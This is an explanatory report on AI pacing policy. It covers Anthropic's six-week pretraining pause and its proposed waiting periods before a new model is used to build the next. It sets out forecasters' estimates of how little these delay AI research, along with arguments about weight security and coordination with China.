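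*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", disagrees about the effect on capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

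The main reason is that Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep running experiments and improving existing models through later stages of training. When the new run starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover see the same weakness in an OpenAI proposal for common limits on pretraining, which wouldn't cover advances made by other means.

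Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period: for 14 days after it develops a new frontier model, it won't use the model to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects the wait to do more than the pretraining delay, because it slows the use of each new model to build the next.

| Waiting period, if applied to every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
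|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model, so its similar results are not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two.

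The forecast of 2 to 3 days covers only calendar time, and Anthropic may gain more from the delay than that. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, they would create an uncontrolled model with no capability lag, so six weeks of security work could be worth far more than three days. Both views of the delay's length can be right, since Anthropic could release its next product six weeks late without slowing AI research much.

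One company can't hold back much further than this while others continue. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland favours a pause, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown lasting many years would need an agreement with China.

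The same lead limits danielms's proposal to stop frontier development and leave open-weight models alone. If American companies stopped for a year, Chinese developers could reach the same level and publish the weights. A ban would work only if it set a fixed level of capability and applied to any developer that reached it, including those well behind today.
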